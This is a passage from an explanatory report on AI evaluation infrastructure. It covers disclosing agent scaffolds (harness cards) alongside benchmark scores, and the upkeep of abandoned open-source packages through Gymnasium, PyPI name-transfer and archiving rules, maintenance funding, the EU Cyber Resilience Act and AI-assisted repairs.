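| Known-answer tests | Yes, if one reply contains "I" | Yes, if they check the full prompt | No | Yes, if the team repeats them |
| Second implementation | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps, if the scores begin to diverge |
| Reading samples | Yes | Yes | No | Unlikely |

A team that used only the first three would be well protected against a hijack like LiteLLM's but would miss the other failures. A small research group could cover all four with little effort by using a lock file with hashes, a few dozen known answers and an hour of reading.

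### Disclosing the scaffold

Most of these checks require access to the pipeline, which readers of a published score usually don't have, so they must rely on what the developers disclose. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes that every published score for an AI agent come with a "harness card" describing the scaffold, which the paper calls a harness. The card would cover the agent's tools, its limits on steps and time, what it keeps in memory, how it retries after errors, how it checks its work, which actions it records, and what it needs permission to do.

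The paper cites large differences between scaffolds. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% with the same two, and a third model's scores differed by nearly 48 points. By comparison, the six leading models on SWE-bench Pro, all using the standard scaffold, were within 4.9 points of one another. Some of the paper's other examples come from companies writing about their own products, so they may show unusually successful changes.

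The researchers also ran an experiment with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models with three scaffolds, twice each, and averaged the results:

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

A different model ranked first with each scaffold. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The scaffold accounted for 7.8 times as much of the variance in scores as the model did.

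That ratio depends heavily on the design. The researchers chose models with similar scores but deliberately different scaffolds, so the scaffold was likely to matter more. Some changes of rank also reflect very small differences in score. With the improved scaffold, Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 by half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. The experiment is good evidence that scaffolds matter, but weaker evidence about which model is best with each scaffold.

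One objection is that better models will manage their own memory and recover from their own mistakes, making the scaffold less important. According to the paper, Anthropic has redesigned the scaffold in Claude Code as its models have improved, but hasn't removed it. That is recent practice, which could change with future models. Others argue that separating the scaffold from the model is artificial because the scaffold is part of the product. The paper also says buyers should judge the two together, but a ranking of models is supposed to compare the models themselves.

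Using the same scaffold for every model would be simpler than asking readers to compare cards. The paper calls this one fair method, but notes that any standard scaffold will suit some models better than others. It recommends disclosing the scaffold in either case. For a fuller comparison, it proposes testing at least two models with at least two scaffolds, which means paying for at least four sets of runs. It also acknowledges that disclosure may not stop developers from choosing the scaffold that makes their model look best.

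The experiment measured the effect of scaffolds, but not whether harness cards help readers make better comparisons. Cards would probably help explain deliberate differences, such as a longer time limit. They would be less useful for accidental faults, because developers can only disclose what they know. A card for Gringras's BBQ follow-up could have correctly named the dataset, the models and the agent packages without mentioning that the answer options never reached the models.

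## Who takes over when a maintainer leaves?

When someone finds a fault in an orphaned package, nobody with publishing rights is available to release a fix. Sometimes a new organisation continues the project, a company makes its own version, or an existing foundation adopts it. In other cases nobody takes over, and users have to work around the old package.

### From Gym to Gymnasium

Much reinforcement learning takes place in environments, programs such as games or simulated robots that respond to a model's actions. OpenAI released Gym in 2016 to give researchers a standard way to connect their learning code to an environment. Gym also included environments that became widely used benchmarks. According to the Farama Foundation (2022), a nonprofit that maintains reinforcement learning software, people had installed Gym more than 43 million times by October 2022, and over 32,000 GitHub projects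 used it.

OpenAI put few resources into Gym after its release, and by late 2020 nobody maintained it. In early 2021 OpenAI gave control of the repository to the developers of PettingZoo, a similar library for environments with several agents. At that point Gym often didn't install correctly. The new team fixed bugs throughout the code, removed dependencies on obsolete software and wrote the first full documentation. In October 2022 the team announced the Farama Foundation and moved development to a copy of Gym called Gymnasium, because it wanted a neutral owner for the project and extra permissions that would make releases easier.

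Users of the latest Gym release could switch to the first Gymnasium release by changing one line, because the two were otherwise identical. According to a notice in the Gym documentation, Gymnasium is the replacement and Gym will receive no further fixes. *PyFlyt* (2023), a paper on a drone simulator, reports that several popular environment libraries had moved to Gymnasium by 2023, including ViZDoom and Minigrid.

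Projects on older versions of Gym needed more work, because the team had changed the core interface. The new interface distinguishes an episode that ends because the agent succeeded or failed from one that stops because time ran out. Learning code that treats one as the other can incorrectly estimate how much reward was still to come, without raising an error.

Volunteers did all this work, and in 2022 the Farama Foundation was asking for donations so it could employ its main developers. It now has 12 core members and counts more than 400 million installations across its libraries, though that total doesn't show how many people still use the old Gym.

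### Company forks, foundations and no successor

A company that needs a package can fork it, which means developing its own copy separately. OpenAI's Atari-Py and Google DeepMind's Xitari were both forks of the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which tests models on old Atari games. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0* recounts that differences between the versions made the ALE's original developers worry that researchers couldn't reproduce one another's results. The developers and both companies agreed to merge the changes back into the ALE, and Gymnasium 1.0 completed the merge.

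The ALE hadn't been completely abandoned, since its authors were still available to negotiate. When the original maintainer has gone, nobody may be able to merge the forks, as with the many copies of fastText on PyPI. A company also fixes what it needs for its own work and can stop when its needs change.

Farama's founders argued that forks are particularly unsuitable for benchmarks, because everyone needs exactly the same version. They preferred a nonprofit owner that would outlast any one developer or company. By October 2022 the foundation had adopted several existing projects, including MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks for testing agents. But foundations usually choose well-known tools, and Farama addressed its invitation to owners of "widely-used" software. Foundations are still taking on AI projects. Deutscher (2026), in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI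 tools*, reports that one such foundation expanded again in October.

Nobody took over mujoco-py, which connected Python to MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot tasks. A different package, mujoco, does the same job, and Gym's developers built new versions of their environments for it. But the older versions still needed mujoco-py, and about three years later this made it hard for Gymnasium to support Python 3.13. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gymnasium* shows that the developers then moved the old environments into a separate package. Researchers can still install the old environments to compare new results with old ones, but those environments still depend on the unmaintained mujoco-py.

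| Route | Case | Who pays | Who can publish | Did users move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor organisation | Gymnasium | Volunteers at first, with an appeal for donations | Farama | Several major libraries had by 2023 |
| Company fork | Atari-Py | OpenAI | OpenAI | Gym used it until the forks merged |
| Foundation adoption | MiniWoB++ | Volunteers at first, with an appeal for donations | Farama | The project had switched to Gymnasium by 2023 |
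| No successor | mujoco-py | Nobody | The original owner | Some did, but the oldest environments still need it |

### Taking over a name on PyPI

A new maintainer who can publish under the old name reaches existing users through an ordinary update. PyPI's *Name Retention* policy, also known as PEP 541, sets strict conditions for this. PyPI treats a project as abandoned only if all of the following are true:

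- PyPI's staff can't reach the owner after at least three attempts. They stop trying after six weeks.
- The project has had no release in the past twelve months.
- The owner hasn't been active on the project's home page, if it has one.

The volunteer must also show that they tried to contact the owner and have improved their own fork, and explain why publishing it under a different name wouldn't be good enough. If the owner replies and refuses, PyPI won't transfer the name, no matter how long ago the last release was.

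Suppose a volunteer wants to repair word2number, the number converter that EleutherAI's evaluation harness installs. Its last release was in 2017, so it easily meets the twelve-month condition. The volunteer might find it harder to explain why publishing a repaired copy under a new name would not be enough, because EleutherAI could switch to that copy by editing one line of its dependency list. That would fix the harness but not the other programs that install word2number.

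The policy covers transfers of a whole project name, so an outsider can't use it to publish a single fix for an absent owner. It specifically excludes cases where the owner has accepted a fix into the repository but never released it, even if they promised to. langdetect has an accepted but unreleased change, so this exclusion could apply to it. Even a new owner would have to publish a new version, because PyPI stops accepting new files for a release after 14 days.

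PyPI's transfer rules frustrate honest volunteers, but a transfer lets a stranger send code to everyone who installs the package. The attackers behind ctx and event-stream both gained that power. Letting a volunteer publish one reviewed fix would be safer than a full transfer, but PyPI would need people who could review the code.

Staff shortages used to make the process very slow. In an old forum thread, *Is PEP 541 still the correct solution?*, the infrastructure director of the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, ranked name requests last among six kinds of support work and noted that volunteers could "choose another name". In another thread, *Official zephyr-project getting desperate with 2 months-old PEP 541 name claim*, the developers of an operating system had waited two months for an answer.

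PyPI has since hired a support specialist, who describes clearing the backlog in a post by PyPI (2026). According to the annual review by PyPI (2025), the registry handled more than 500 name requests in 2025, and the average wait for a first look fell to under a week, after a backlog of nine months. A decision can take longer, because the attempts to reach the owner can still take six weeks.

### Archiving a project

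Since January 2025, an owner who wants to stop maintaining a project on PyPI can mark it as archived (PyPI, 2025). Archiving blocks new releases and displays a notice, but people can still install the package, and the owner can reverse the decision. Previously, owners had to publish another release to mark a package as inactive in its PyPI metadata.

Since August 2025, installers have also been able to read a project's status automatically and warn users (PyPI, 2025). The standard includes a "deprecated" status for obsolete packages that may have a replacement, but PyPI didn't support it at the time. The main weakness is that projects are marked "active" by default, so if an owner disappears without archiving a package, it stays "active" indefinitely.

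### What maintainers and users wanted

Most owners of inactive packages don't plan to announce that they have stopped. *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2024) examined 415,151 PyPI packages as of January 2023. It classed 103,733 as inactive, meaning that they had gone a year without a code change and were overdue for a release based on their past release intervals. It found 9,173 packages that were archived on GitHub or had some other notice that maintenance had ended. The paper reports this as 1% of inactive packages, but by its own counts the share could be as high as about 9%.

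The researchers also surveyed package developers and users. Of the developers of inactive packages, 75.4% had no plans to announce the end of maintenance, while 89.5% of the users of deprecated packages wanted to know. Many developers lacked the time, and 38.1% weren't sure how to make an announcement. Some didn't know whether anyone used their package. Two-thirds of the users hadn't noticed that a package they relied on was deprecated, even though the deprecation notice was at least six months old.

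Users mostly wanted a warning during installation or by email, along with the name of an alternative. Only 8.7% of the notices named an alternative, although 39.1% of the developers surveyed knew of one. More than a third of users wanted guidance on taking over a package, and one user who had decided to maintain a dependency thought PyPI's requirements were too high. Zhong and colleagues suggest a second procedure with looser requirements and a warning to users about the risks.

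Only 118 of the 2,000 developers invited and 106 of the 2,000 users invited gave valid answers. People who care about maintenance were probably more likely to reply, so the real share of developers willing to make an announcement could be even lower. PyPI later added an archived status, which makes announcements easier but can't help if the owner has lost interest. One developer told the researchers that he no longer cared about PyPI once he had posted a notice on GitHub.

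### Who pays for maintenance?

AI companies have begun to pay for open-source security. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced grants totalling $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The money went to two of the foundation's security programmes, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). In October Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, allocated $1 million to maintainers, foundations and critical dependencies, according to Linuxiac's *Sentry Pledges $1 Million to Open Source Maintainers* (2026).

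Governments pay for some maintenance too, for example through Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, but public money can come with conditions. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation withdrew its proposal for a $1.5 million US government grant to improve the security of Python and PyPI, because it wouldn't accept the terms.

These sums are small compared with the amount of software that needs maintenance. Split equally among the 5,874 repositories behind Nesbitt's critical packages, the $12.5 million would give each about $2,100. The funders don't split it equally. They have good reason to concentrate on software whose security flaws could affect millions of people, so they are unlikely to fund repairs to a scorer that misreads fractions.

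An abandoned package also has nobody to apply for a grant or do the work it would fund. Small research tools are more likely to benefit from grants indirectly. For example, Alpha-Omega supports two of the Python Software Foundation's security staff and helped pay for PyPI's archived status and machine-readable markers, which are available to every package on the registry.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

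The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of software and connected devices. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026. Under the timetable in OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026), an early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the fuller notification.

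Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to check the components they build into their products and handle security flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's July guidance, explains that using an open-source component doesn't make a manufacturer responsible for the component's compliance. The manufacturer's product still has to comply even if the component's maintainer has disappeared, which gives the manufacturer a reason to repair or replace the component.

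The Act also creates the role of open-source steward, for organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. From December 2027, stewards must have a security policy and a process for handling flaws, and must cooperate with authorities, according to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*. They can't be fined. Only an organisation can be a steward, and individuals who publish free software are outside the Act's scope.

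The Act leaves out much of the software in AI pipelines. A volunteer who gives away a parser has no duties under it. It also generally doesn't cover software that runs only on a company's servers, which would include most hosted classifiers. It would cover an evaluation program that a company sells for customers to install, along with the small packages inside it. But the Act deals with cybersecurity, so it wouldn't require the company to fix a scorer that marks correct answers wrong, unless the fault also created a security risk.

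The Act doesn't settle who should pay maintainers either. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026) lists this among the Act's unresolved problems, along with the lack of any published technical standards as of September. Volunteers may get more messages from manufacturers asking for help with flaws, but no money.

### Can AI do the maintenance?

AI can make audits and repairs much cheaper. AWS cites Anthropic's February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 had found and validated more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. Many of the faults in small AI components are also easy to fix or test for. The repair for fastText changed one function call, and a model could write tests for a number converter in minutes. A research group that could never afford to hire someone to inspect its scorers might be able to afford an AI audit.

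The same ability has caused a surge of reports, which the Linux Foundation calls unprecedented. Helping maintainers handle it is one purpose of the $12.5 million. Wrong reports take as much time as accurate ones, without improving the software. A volunteer who has four hours a week and needs half an hour for each report can handle eight. If AI tools produce 20 a week, the queue grows by 12 a week, or more than 600 in a year.

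Better reports of flaws would help, especially if they came with a tested repair. In November 2026, OpenSSF published a guide to using AI to find, validate and fix flaws, according to Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026). A maintainer still has to decide whether to trust the repair, and the xz backdoor showed that a contributor's record of good patches isn't enough reason to trust the next one.

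Packages that nobody maintains usually lack people who can publish a fix more than people who can write one. Many of the dead repositories in Nesbitt's count already have proposed changes waiting, and AI could add thousands more without any being released. AI could help more where an active project depends on the dead package. For example, EleutherAI could have a model write a replacement for word2number, compare their outputs on the same inputs, and include the new code in its own harness.

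If each team had its own converter, a fault in one would affect only that team's scores. But the teams might treat unusual answers differently, as the various ROUGE packages do, which would make their scores harder to compare. A shared replacement avoids this problem if somebody agrees to maintain it.
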